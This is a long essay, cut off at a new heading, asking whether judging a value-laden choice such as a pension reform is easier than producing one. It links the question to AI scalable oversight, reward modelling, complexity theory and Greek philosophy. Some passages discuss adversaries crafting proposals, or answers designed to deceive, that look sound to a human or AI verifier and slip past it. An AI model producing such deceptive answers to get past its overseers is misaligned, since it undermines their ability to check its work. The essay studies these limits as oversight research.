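# Is it easier to judge an ethical or political choice than to make one?

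## The assumption that judging is easier than producing

For many tasks, judging a proposal, meaning deciding whether it is good, takes far less work than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can verify the finished grid in a minute or two by checking that each row, column and 3-by-3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the digits, and if two checkers disagree, they can look again to find out which of them made a mistake.

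A government might propose a pension reform that raises the retirement age from 65 to 68 over fifteen years and lets pensions grow more slowly than wages. Someone could read the bill in an afternoon, but to judge whether it is good they would need a forecast of births, wages and life expectancy several decades out, some idea of how employers will treat a job applicant of 66, and a view on how much today's workers owe today's pensioners. Two careful readers may agree on every forecast and still disagree about what workers owe pensioners.

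The sudoku has a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the judge thinks, so anyone can check a judgement against it. The reform is a value-laden choice because its quality depends on what matters and how much, as well as on facts. This difference now matters in practice for AI research, because several plans for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Researchers call the producer the generator and the judge the verifier. The generator–verifier gap is how much easier it is to judge a proposal than to produce one of the same quality.

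### How human verdicts train AI systems

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary, so developers train on people's reactions instead. The system produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The main system then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the system towards answers that score high. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve, which people supply, from how to achieve it, which the learning algorithm finds.

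Training a system on human ratings is attractive because the rater needs to know so little. Someone who teaches by demonstration must be able to do the task, and the pupil then seldom gets far beyond the teacher, whereas a rater only looks at the result. If a program wins at Go, the rater need not know which moves won the game, because the training algorithm determines that. So people could, in principle, train a system to do things they could never do themselves, provided they can recognize a good result. The method also needs relatively little human feedback. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 episodes of training.

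The proviso is essential because the reward model, a measurable proxy for the quality that the developers care about, learns only from the raters' picks. If raters tend to prefer a smooth wrong answer to an awkward right one, the reward model learns the same preference and applies it to every answer it scores. Leike pointed out in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that AI can tackle harder tasks as it progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not grow with it. He expected training on human feedback to start failing once AI could tackle tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

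Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. Leike gives the example of a large body of code written by an AI. A human reviewer will miss many of its bugs, but can fairly easily check another system's claim that a particular input breaks a particular line. In a 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues had proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train a first system on tasks they can judge alone, that system helps them judge a second one on harder tasks, and so on. For an AI that writes novels, the helpers would summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development, so that the rater need not read every draft in full. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is a related method. There is some early evidence that help with judging works. In an experiment Leike cites,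 people given model-written critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. But recursive reward modelling assumes at every step that helping to judge a task is easier than doing it, and the 2018 paper leaves open whether small errors in the early steps grow into large ones later.

### The claim and its defence

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". This is one of two assumptions their programme depends on. By "easier" they mean requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of difficulty in complexity theory.

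They also name an exception. When a question has only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, judging an answer is no easier than producing one, because anyone who can tell that "yes" is right could have given that answer. They think judging becomes easier again once the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to write. Many ethical and political questions have only a few possible answers (convict or acquit, permit or ban, raise the retirement age or leave it), so for these much depends on whether explanations are in fact easier to evaluate.

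Leike and colleagues make two other remarks in the same paper that bear on the pension reform. They list tasks with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, among those that people cannot evaluate unaided. They also leave out of scope whose preferences a system should serve and how to trade off different people's preferences. They say their method works for any ethical outlook as long as someone supplies enough feedback. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but it means that the assumption, as first stated, covers someone who knows what they want and has to recognise it. Much of the difficulty of the reform is that people have not settled what they want from it, or want different things.

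Leike's 2022 essay gives the fullest defence of this assumption. He calls the principle very general and gives examples from several domains. Most computer scientists believe it holds for a large class of formal problems. Spectators can see who is winning a professional game even if they could never play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, including how nice each one is to hold. Employers can assess staff in a fraction of the time the work took, and firms that could not would promote and dismiss people at random. In academic research, he estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two review committees reach the same decision 77% of the time.

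The last figure, for agreement between committees, is the most interesting because research has no objective score, but it is less impressive than it looks. Leike calls the agreement much higher than that between raters of OpenAI's own models, which he gives as 70 to 80%, but only his other figure, 94% agreement on accepting the top-rated papers, is above that range. A selective conference also rejects most submissions, so some agreement is due to chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Agreement between committees shows that reviewers share a standard, but that standard may not pick out good research. Leike partly concedes this when he limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets accepted.

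He acknowledges that the principle sometimes fails. Writing one's signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a string of data is an encrypted dog. Answers designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest ones. He is also unsure how much easier judging is without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer must approve code without running it. Rewriting the code from scratch might then take less work than finding a hidden flaw. His list of consumer products also contains a counterexample, nutritional supplements. Buyers without a laboratory can only take the pills and see how they feel, and many supplements don't do what their labels claim. A voter reading a pension bill is more like these buyers than like someone choosing a phone.

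Leike has said little about politics, and not confidently. In the 2023 talk he gave setting economic policy as an example of a task where people judge badly, and he wondered whether anyone has a good system for telling which policy is good. He hoped that machines would take over the cognitive labour of evaluation and leave people to express their preferences, though he added that this is itself very hard in a complicated setting. This division would work only if people could settle their preferences without doing any of the evaluation. For the pension reform, someone would have to be able to say how much security in old age is worth in forgone wages before working out what either would look like.

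Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more optimistic about AI safety as a whole, but it reports that his team at Anthropic made almost no progress on scalable oversight for hard tasks without clear criteria, despite spending a good part of 2025 on it. They do not really know why, but their best guess is that the tasks of this sort for which they have labelled answers do not benefit from reasoning. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce.

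### What makes a task easy to check

Leike argues from examples. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, tries to identify what easily verified tasks have in common, and breaks verifiability into five conditions. His "law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do it.

| Wei's condition | Finished sudoku | Pension reform |
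|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are | Met | Fails. People who accept the same forecasts weigh workers against pensioners differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Nearly met | Fails. A serious reading takes weeks, and the effects take decades |
| Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at once | Met | Fails if checking means trying, since a country can run one system at a time; a panel can compare several on paper |
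| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Met | Fails, by an amount nobody can measure |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions by how good they are | Fails. A grid is right or wrong | Met for any single measure, such as the deficit in 2050; fails for the reform as a whole until someone fixes the weights |

The pension reforms' failures are connected. Measuring how noisy the verdicts on the reforms are would require comparing them with the reforms' true quality, which isn't available because the reforms fail the first condition. The sudoku fails only the fifth condition, which is the easiest to do without. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks don't meet it either, and that averaging over many right-or-wrong items still yields a graded score.

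Wei thinks that checking can be as hard as producing, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Finding out whether the reform works would also take years, although drafting a workable reform takes real effort.

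He adds that people can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does nearly the same for code. A finance ministry can do something similar by publishing an actuarial model, which lets any reader check in minutes whether the sums balance under stated assumptions, but it is harder to imagine an answer key for how to divide the burden between generations.

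### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of gap

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, which people do almost without error though nobody can spell out the rule. Tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and it took an experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905 to dislodge the idea. Bowkis and colleagues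 argue that on such tasks human approval does not indicate that an answer is correct, so training on approval cannot be enough.

Value-laden choices occur at both ends of that range. Nobody needs a theory of justice to reject a plan to balance the pension fund by confiscating the savings of one religious minority. The retirement-age reform is harder to judge, and *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a LessWrong post on evaluating AI, helps explain why. It traces fuzziness to either an unclear goal or a clear goal whose achievement is hard to check. The reform has both problems. People dispute what a pension system is for, and even if they all agreed that it should, say, keep the old out of poverty at the least cost to wages, they would still have to guess at the reform's effects in 2055.

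The term "hard-to-supervise" is awkward to apply to values, because calling a judgement systematically flawed assumes that there is a correct one. Leike makes the same assumption in another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he groups "is the statement true?" with the question of which of two answers is less offensive, and treats both as problems whose ground truth exists but is usually out of reach. This is plainly right for the question of whether the aether exists, but it is a contested philosophical position when applied to offensiveness or fairness between generations.

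Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort the cases differently, by the source of the judge's advantage. They point out that researchers talk of "the" gap between generation and verification while studying different things, and they distinguish at least three gaps. The factual gap is between recall and recognition. A person who cannot name a country's capital, for example, may still pick it from a list. The computational gap occurs in problems like sudoku, where finding a solution takes search and checking one does not. The aesthetic gap is between recognising the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose and being able to match it. Outcomes in the first two cases can be measured cleanly, but aesthetic outputs, they say, "resist objective measurement".

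Some questions about the pension reform are factual, such as whether the bill cites the present contribution rate correctly, and some are computational, such as whether the fund stays solvent on given assumptions. The rest fit poorly under the aesthetic, although in both cases people recognise qualities they cannot define. A reader can respond to a sonnet immediately because all of it is on the page, whereas most of what makes a pension reform good or bad is not in the bill. Davidson and colleagues offer their three categories as a minimum, and value-laden choices may be a fourth.

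### Easier, and easy enough

The 2018 assumption is that judging is easier than producing, which is a claim about relative ease. Supervision needs absolute ease, meaning that judging is easy enough to rely on, and relative ease helps only so far as it brings that within reach. A task can have either kind of ease without the other. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is no easier than adding them, but a patient clerk will get it right. Reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes, on Leike's figures, about an eightieth of the effort of writing one, yet the committees still split on 23% of the papers. A parliamentary analyst who has one week to review a bill that took a ministry three years to produce has a far easier task than the ministry did, but may well miss the clause that matters.

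How easy judging is also depends on which of at least three tasks the judge has to do. Rejecting means spotting a bad option, comparing means ranking two options, and certifying means confirming that an option is good enough or the best available. For a sudoku, these tasks take about the same effort, since one repeated digit is enough to reject a grid and checking every row, column and box is enough to certify it.

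For pension reform, rejecting a bill and comparing two bills are very different tasks. An analyst can reject a bill for a single defect, for example if the government's own figures show the fund running out in year nine. How easy this is depends largely on how bad the bill is. Davidson and colleagues observe that "The capital of France is Banana" is far easier to reject than "The capital of France is London", and the confiscation plan is easy to reject in the same way. Comparing two bills is harder. If one raises the retirement age and the other raises contributions, the first falls harder on manual workers who die early and the second on the young, so ranking the bills means weighing the burdens on these groups against each other. Reward models are trained on comparisons of this kind, and a rater who prefers the first bill may still think neither is fit to enact.

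When a decision is hard to reverse, supervisors most need a judge who can certify that a choice is good, and success at rejecting bad choices is poor evidence of that ability. When Davidson and colleagues retrained language models on updated facts, the models gave the new answer to an open question, but confirmed both the old answer and the new one when asked about each in turn. A judge like that could reject an obviously wrong answer such as "Banana" every time and still be useless for certifying. High accuracy can also be misleading. If nine proposals in ten are good, a judge who approves everything is right 90% of the time, which is why Davidson and colleagues score a verifier only on how far it exceeds that baseline. Certifying that a bill is the best available also takes much more than certifying that it is good enough, because the analyst has to know what else the ministry could have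 drafted.

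## What the judge is spared, and what not

One simple way to score a choice is to list the futures it could lead to, ask how good each would be, and give more weight to the likelier ones. In symbols,

V(a) = Σ p(s|a) · u(s)

Here V(a) is the value of option a, such as one version of the pension bill, and s is a possible future. The forecast p(s|a) is the probability of that future if parliament enacts the bill, the valuation u(s) is how good that future would be, and Σ means adding up over all possible futures.

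The judge receives a single option and so skips the producer's search for the one with the highest V. But to work out V(a), the judge still needs p and u, and the text of the bill contains neither. The ministry will usually attach its own forecast, which helps only as far as the judge can trust it, and a ministry that wants to pass its bill has a motive to make the forecast favorable.

The formula counts only outcomes, and many people think that promises and rights matter too. They can include some of this by giving a low u to any future the government reached by breaking its word, or by ruling out forbidden options before doing the sum. Even people who judge by outcomes may not use the formula as a step-by-step procedure. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard of right action rather than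 a strict procedure for deciding. This distinction helps a philosopher who wants to know what makes a reform good more than it helps a judge, who has to apply the standard before the vote.

### A bill with twenty clauses

Suppose the pension bill has 20 clauses and the ministry can include or omit each one. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions. Suppose also that how well a version works depends on 30 uncertain yes-or-no events, such as whether the birth rate keeps falling, whether employers hire people of 66, and whether the markets crash in the first decade. That gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible futures.

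A ministry that tried everything would have to check every version in every future, about 1.1 million billion pairs. The judge has only one version to check, in 1.07 billion futures. That makes the judge's task a million times easier, but at one check per second it would still take about 34 years, compared with about 36 million years for the ministry.

Nobody works like this, because there are shortcuts. If each event adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value, whatever else happens, the judge can multiply each event's probability by its amount and add up the 30 results in minutes. But such shortcuts tend to help the producer too. If each clause adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the ministry can go through the 20 clauses one at a time and keep those that help, without considering the million versions.

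Stenseke illustrates the problem with such shortcuts using a salad bar with 30 ingredients. A diner who rates each ingredient separately and takes all the good ones needs only 30 steps, but may combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. If the taste of a mixture doesn't follow from the taste of its parts, the diner has over a billion possible salads to consider. The clauses of a bill can interact in the same way. Raising the retirement age may be fair if disability pensions are generous, and trimming disability pensions may be fair if people can retire early. But a bill that does both leaves a 62-year-old roofer whose back is ruined with nothing to live on.

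To isolate the work of searching, Stenseke imagines an oracle that returns the moral value of any course of action in one step. Finding the best of n single actions then takes about n questions, and finding the best plan of up to two actions takes on the order of n². If the decision-maker may combine any number of actions, the number of questions grows like 2ⁿ, and faster still if the order matters. Four possible actions give 15 combinations and 64 ordered plans, while 20 give about a million combinations and 6.6 billion billion ordered plans.

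Working out p and u is nearly all of the judge's job, and this oracle supplies both. With that work left out, the judge would need to ask only one question, and the generator–verifier gap for moral choices would be very large and grow with every extra action.

### What rejecting, comparing and certifying require

The judge can sometimes reject a bill without knowing the exact value of V. Let u run from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best, and suppose the present pension system is worth 0.5. The judge then only has to show that V can't reach 0.5. Say the bill has a 60% chance of emptying the fund, and no future with an empty fund is worth more than 0.1. Even if every other future were perfect, V would be at most 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, so the judge can reject the bill without examining the remaining 40%.

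This rejection requires very little agreement about values. Anyone who puts an empty pension fund near the bottom of the scale will reach it, whatever they think workers owe pensioners. But it also relies on the figure of 0.5 for the present system, which depends on a forecast too. Only a flat prohibition can be applied without any forecast. If confiscating a minority's savings is prohibited, for example, a judge can find the offending clause by reading the bill.

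To certify that a bill is good enough, the judge has to show that V can't fall below some bar. Suppose the judge has studied futures that make up 60% of the probability, and they average 0.9. Then V lies somewhere between 0.54 and 0.94. If the bar is 0.7, whether V reaches it depends on the futures the judge hasn't studied yet.

Rejecting and certifying are symmetric on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, so neither is harder in principle. Certifying is harder in practice because public policy can usually do much more harm than good. If ordinary success counts as +1, no change as 0 and ruin as −1,000, a judge who finds one path to ruin with a probability of 1 in 500 can reject the bill without looking further. To certify the bill as better than no change, the judge must examine nearly everything that could happen and show that the total probability of ruin is below about 1 in 1,000.

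Comparing two bills can take less knowledge than scoring either of them. The difference between them is

V(a) − V(b) = Σ [p(s|a) − p(s|b)] · u(s)

so any future that both bills make equally likely drops out. If they differ only in what they pay to widows, the judge can mostly leave out the birth rate, provided that the birth rate doesn't change how much the payments matter. In the best case one bill does at least as well as the other whatever happens, for example because it is the same bill with a drafting error corrected, and then the judge needs no probabilities at all. Bills that real parties fight over are seldom like this. When each does better in some futures and for some people, the judge needs both p and u again, and needs them more precisely if the two values are close.

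To certify that a bill is the best of its kind, a judge has to show that V(a) is at least as high as V(b) for each of the other 1,048,575 versions, which means doing the whole search that they had skipped. The only way to avoid that search is to prove an upper limit on the score. If no version can score above 0.8 and this one scores 0.8, the judge doesn't need to check the others. Engineers can often prove such a limit when allocating resources under linear constraints, because the solution to a companion problem shows that nothing better exists. No one has a similar method for pension law, and if a ministry thinks of a 21st clause, the number of versions doubles.

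### Sampling instead of counting

The judge could avoid most of the 1.07 billion futures by sampling. Suppose there were a trustworthy simulator, a program that takes a bill and returns one future at random, with the right probability. The judge would score that future between 0 and 1, repeat this many times, and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average is off by more than ε after n runs is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough, which is ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) rounded up.

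The number of possible futures doesn't appear in this formula, so the judge would still need only 738 runs if there were 300 uncertain events instead of 30. Sampling therefore lets the judge certify that a bill is good enough even when there are too many futures to count. It helps much less with certifying that a bill is the best. To have all 1,048,576 estimates within 0.05 at once, again with 95% confidence, the judge would need 3,511 runs per version, or about 3.7 billion in total. Even then, the judge would know only that the version with the highest estimate is within 0.1 of the true best.

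Sampling also misses rare events. The judge needs about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster even once, and in 738 runs the chance is below one in a thousand. Such a disaster barely changes an average between 0 and 1 if it is about as bad as other bad outcomes. But if it is a million times worse than the whole difference between a good reform and a poor one, a 0-to-1 scale that includes it must place all ordinary reforms in the top millionth, and an estimate accurate to within 0.05 can't tell them apart.

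Someone also has to read each of the 738 simulated societies and score how good it is, which would take more than 18 working weeks at an hour each. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the error from random sampling. If the judge scores the societies with a mistaken u, or the simulator gives a crash half its real probability, the average will converge to the wrong number.

No such simulator of society exists. Actuarial models take births, wages and returns as given, but the judge is unsure of those very things. For now, the judge must rely on human forecasts instead.

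### Why NP makes checking look easy

Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking is easier than finding, and people often cite it to support the general principle. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. In an exhaustive search, the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, for boards of any size, because a finished grid is a certificate. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

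The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people conclude too much from the example of NP problems. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The example therefore shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, and we can't infer from it whether a pension reform is easy to judge.

Even if an oracle again supplies V, the judge may have no short certificate that a version is the best. With the oracle, the question "Is there a version worth more than 0.8?" is in NP, because any such version is its own certificate. But a version is the best only if no better one exists, and in general there is no known short certificate that something doesn't exist. Stenseke's diner can judge any one salad in a second but can't tell that it is the best without going through the others.

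*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) analyzes the case where there is no oracle and actions have uncertain effects. In its toy example, each attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and building a sand castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. A judge given the plan "dig, dig, build" can calculate that two attempts produce a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. This is easy because the example has only two yes-or-no facts, moat and castle, and so four possible states, whereas a world with 30 such facts has over a billion.

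They considered worlds described compactly, by listing the facts and how each action affects them. In such a world, deciding whether a given plan reaches its goal with more than a certain probability is PP-complete. PP is a class of yes-or-no problems that depend on a majority. A typical one asks whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables is true for more than half of the 2ⁿ ways of filling them in. One can show that at least one way works by producing it, so that question is in NP. To show that most ways work, one may have to count them, because nobody knows a shortcut that always succeeds. PP contains all of NP, and "complete" means as hard as anything in the class. So judging a plan under uncertainty is, in the worst case, at least as hard as solving a sudoku, which is thought to be harder than checking a finished one.

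Finding a plan is harder still. Littman and colleagues show that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is NP^PP-complete, which roughly means guessing a plan and then checking it with a PP computation. Their standard example fits the pension bill almost exactly. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that the formula is true in most cases when chance sets the rest. Let the first 20 variables be the bill's clauses and the other 30 the events, with every combination of events equally likely, and let the formula define which results are acceptable. The ministry has to set the first 20 variables, while the judge receives them already set and has to count the combinations of the other 30 that give an acceptable result.

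Littman and colleagues find that, for most kinds of plan, the producer's problem amounts to guessing a plan and then solving the judge's problem. In a world without chance, checking a fixed sequence of actions takes polynomial time, while finding one is NP-complete. Chance makes both tasks harder. If the complexity classes involved differ, as most experts believe, judging a plan is then still easier than producing one, but it is no longer easy.

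These theorems assume that the plan is no longer than the description of the world, that it contains no loops, and that its goal is fixed in advance. If someone lists every state, as with the four states of the beach, evaluating a plan becomes easy again, but only relative to the length of the list, which for 30 facts has about a billion entries.

If the plan may contain loops, evaluating a plan is in the same complexity class as finding one. Both are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, and they may take exponential time. This holds even when there is only one possible action, so that the producer has almost nothing to choose. Some pension laws contain something like a loop, such as a rule that resets the retirement age every five years in line with life expectancy. Most of the difficulty of such a rule is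 in working out what it will do over many rounds, which both the drafter and the judge must do.

Evaluating a plan can be so hard because the theorem requires an exact answer to whether the probability is above the threshold. With 30 variables, one case in a billion can decide a majority, and no feasible sample will detect that. A judge who can tolerate an error of 0.05 avoids these cases and can estimate the plan's value from 738 samples. The compact descriptions provide a simulator for generating these samples, since a computer can produce the next state by flipping weighted coins.

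Sampling becomes harder again when the judge has evidence to take into account. Stenseke surveys results on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each link. If the causes form a simple chain, the judge can work through them step by step. For networks in general, exact inference is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), and so is approximate inference. For example, a judge who wants to know how the reform will do given this year's economic figures can keep only the simulated histories that match those figures. If one in a million matches, the rest of the work is wasted. Approximation becomes feasible if no probability in the network is close to zero, but Stenseke warns that nothing guarantees this condition holds in reality. For a pension fund, the events with small probabilities include wars, epidemics and crashes.

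These results concern worst cases, so they may matter less for judging real policies. Stenseke adds that small problems stay manageable, that people have good rules of thumb, and that polynomial time doesn't sharply divide what can be done from what can't. His firm conclusion is that *perfect* moral machines are impossible, and a judge may not need perfection. Still, the results show that complexity theory alone doesn't guarantee that uncertain plans are easy to judge.

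They also take half of the formula as given. Stenseke assumes that a value function comes with the problem, and Littman and colleagues assume a goal. A buyer who wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values has a tiny problem by comparison, with perhaps twenty models to choose from. If she could write down a function that scored refrigerators by those values, she could score all twenty. But she can't write down that function, and a faster computer wouldn't help her. The same is true of u for the pension reform, except that millions of people would have to live with the function.

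### Borderline cases and adversaries

Outside NP, producing a solution can be easier than checking one. Wentworth's example is the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a computer program will finish or run for ever. It is easy to write a program that finishes, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish.

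Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people trust checking more because of everyday experience than because of theorems. His examples were much like Leike's and included peer review. He added that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In his view, the halting example shows only that making something with a certain property can be easier than deciding whether a borderline case has it. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one of twelve inches, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes fine instruments and a definition of "tall". The judge can instead ask for a taller pile, just as a judge who gets a baffling program can ask for a plainer one.

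Wentworth answered that the real problem is adversaries. A judge has to handle whatever proposals come in, and someone who wants to get a bad proposal approved will look for one that seems clearly fine, so the judge never has the doubt that would lead to sending it back. He also thought Christiano's examples depend on low stakes. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them, he argued, because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and if missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

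Christiano and Wentworth's disagreement came closest to being testable when they discussed hidden flaws in software. Christiano granted that finding a flaw is hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything. But like Leike, he expected AI systems to point flaws out and people to confirm them easily. He asked for an example of a flaw that stayed hard to confirm after it had been pointed out. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano thought one could still look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software, a working attack proves the flaw is real.

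Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about software, because the attack provides a ground truth. The pension reform has no equivalent before it takes effect. His point about flaws also applies more to rejecting a bill than to certifying one. If a helper keeps reporting real flaws, the judge can reject or repair each draft. When the reports stop, the judge still has to decide whether the bill is sound or the helper can't find the remaining flaws.

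Sending back borderline cases works well when there is slack. Making a sand pile twice as tall as necessary takes only a little more sand, and a programmer can nearly always write a plainer program. A pension reform seldom has such slack. To make it clearly good for today's workers, the ministry would have to cut pensions further, and vice versa. There may be no version that is clearly good by everyone's standards. A judge who keeps returning the bill until one turns up is in effect choosing the present system, which has a V of its own and may be running out of money.

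*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's later attempt to locate the disagreement, suggests that the slogan that checking is easier than producing understates what Christiano believes. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. If so, they disagree mainly about how easy checking is in absolute terms, rather than relative to producing. The judge of the 20-clause bill, for example, had a millionfold advantage over the ministry but still had 34 years of work to do.

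Producers also have the advantage that they can keep to the parts of the subject they understand, whereas a judge has to deal with whatever arrives. For this reason, programmers often find it easier to write their own code than to check a stranger's. A ministry that can't predict whether employers will hire people of 66 can draft a bill that doesn't depend on the answer, perhaps by paying for pensions out of general taxation. An analyst who is given a bill that does depend on it has to make the prediction or admit that she can't.

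The judge can avoid some of these difficulties by restricting which proposals to consider. Someone who receives programs can require a proof that each one halts, and refuse any whose proof is too long to follow. The halting problem is then no longer an obstacle, but the rule also excludes some programs that would have been fine. A parliament could likewise refuse any pension bill that relies on a mechanism no country has tried. It would lose some good reforms, and a bill that uses only tried mechanisms can still be unfair.

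## What a value judgement is checked against

An analyst might assign a value of 0.7 to one possible future of the pension system. She could be wrong about how likely that future is, but it is less clear whether she can be wrong about its value. If she can, there must be something the number could fail to match, and how hard her job is depends on what that is and how she could find it out.

### The guest, the citizen and the quack

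The best-known ancient case for the judge is Aristotle's. He saw some truth in the view that the many, rather than the few best, should hold power in a city. One objection was that only someone who could heal a patient is fit to judge whether a doctor has done so. On this reasoning, doctors should answer to other doctors, and likewise only people who understand government should elect officials and hold them to account.

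Aristotle answered that ordinary people may be worse judges than experts individually but as good or better together, just as a feast with many contributors can be better than one provided by a single host. He also thought that some things are judged better by their users than by their makers. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a ship's pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

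Only the second answer favours judges over producers. Many people *made* the shared feast, so if the comparison works, it applies to drafting laws as much as to judging them. Aristotle didn't go that far. He wanted the people to elect officials and hold them to account, but he thought it dangerous to let them serve in the highest offices. Scholars also dispute whether he meant that the many know more collectively. In *Not Talking but Thinking*, Cammack (2013) mentions having challenged that reading in a separate article.

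The pilot has better evidence than the carpenter because the pilot has tried the rudder in a swell and found out whether it works, which was true or false before anyone tried it. The guest has something closer to the final word, since the guest's enjoyment is a large part of what makes the feast good. Both have used the thing they are judging, however, whereas someone voting on the pension bill has not yet experienced its effects. Even a guest who has eaten can miss what the cook knows, such as how long the oysters stood in the sun.

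Aristotle thought that most people judge badly when their own interests are involved. The rich conclude that because they have more money, they deserve more of everything. The free-born poor conclude that because they are as free as the rich, they deserve an equal share of everything. Each side mistakes one part of justice for the whole. The same difficulty affects a vote on pension reform, since nearly every voter is drawing a pension, paying for one or hoping for one.

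Translators disagree about whether Pericles, in the funeral speech of 431 BC attributed to him, told the Athenians that everyone can judge a policy although few can originate one. Karl Popper put a version of that line at the front of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In Richard Crawley's 1874 translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenians are "able to judge at all events if we cannot originate". In C. F. Smith's translation, they decide public questions for themselves, or at least try to reach a sound understanding of them. A 2022 adaptation of Crawley's version has them "able to judge, or even propose". The Greek pairs a verb for judging or deciding with one that usually means thinking something over. If Smith is right, Pericles was not talking about who originates policies.

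Four years later the politician Cleon urged the Athenians to stand by their decision to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he defended ordinary people by saying that they distrust their own cleverness, and so judge a speech fairly instead of competing with the speaker. That is a real advantage of judging a speech rather than making one. But Cleon also complained that the assembly behaved like "spectators of words" and judged future undertakings by how well people talked about them.

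In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that no one can judge experts without sharing their expertise. He imagines a person whose only wisdom is the ability to tell knowledge from ignorance in general. This person might notice that a doctor knows something, but couldn't tell a real doctor from someone who pretends or wrongly believes he is one. Testing a doctor means checking whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right, and Socrates says this requires knowledge of medicine.

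Patients can also find out by counting how many of each doctor's patients recover. If the two doctors see similar cases, this takes no medical knowledge, but it does require agreement that recovery is what doctors are for. Socrates raises this issue later in the dialogue. He says that even if no false doctor, pilot or general ever deceived anyone, people would have health, safe voyages and well-made shoes, but would still need a knowledge of good and evil to be sure that any of it benefited them. Counting recoveries can't give them that knowledge, and people disagree about what could.

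### If good means what suitable judges would endorse

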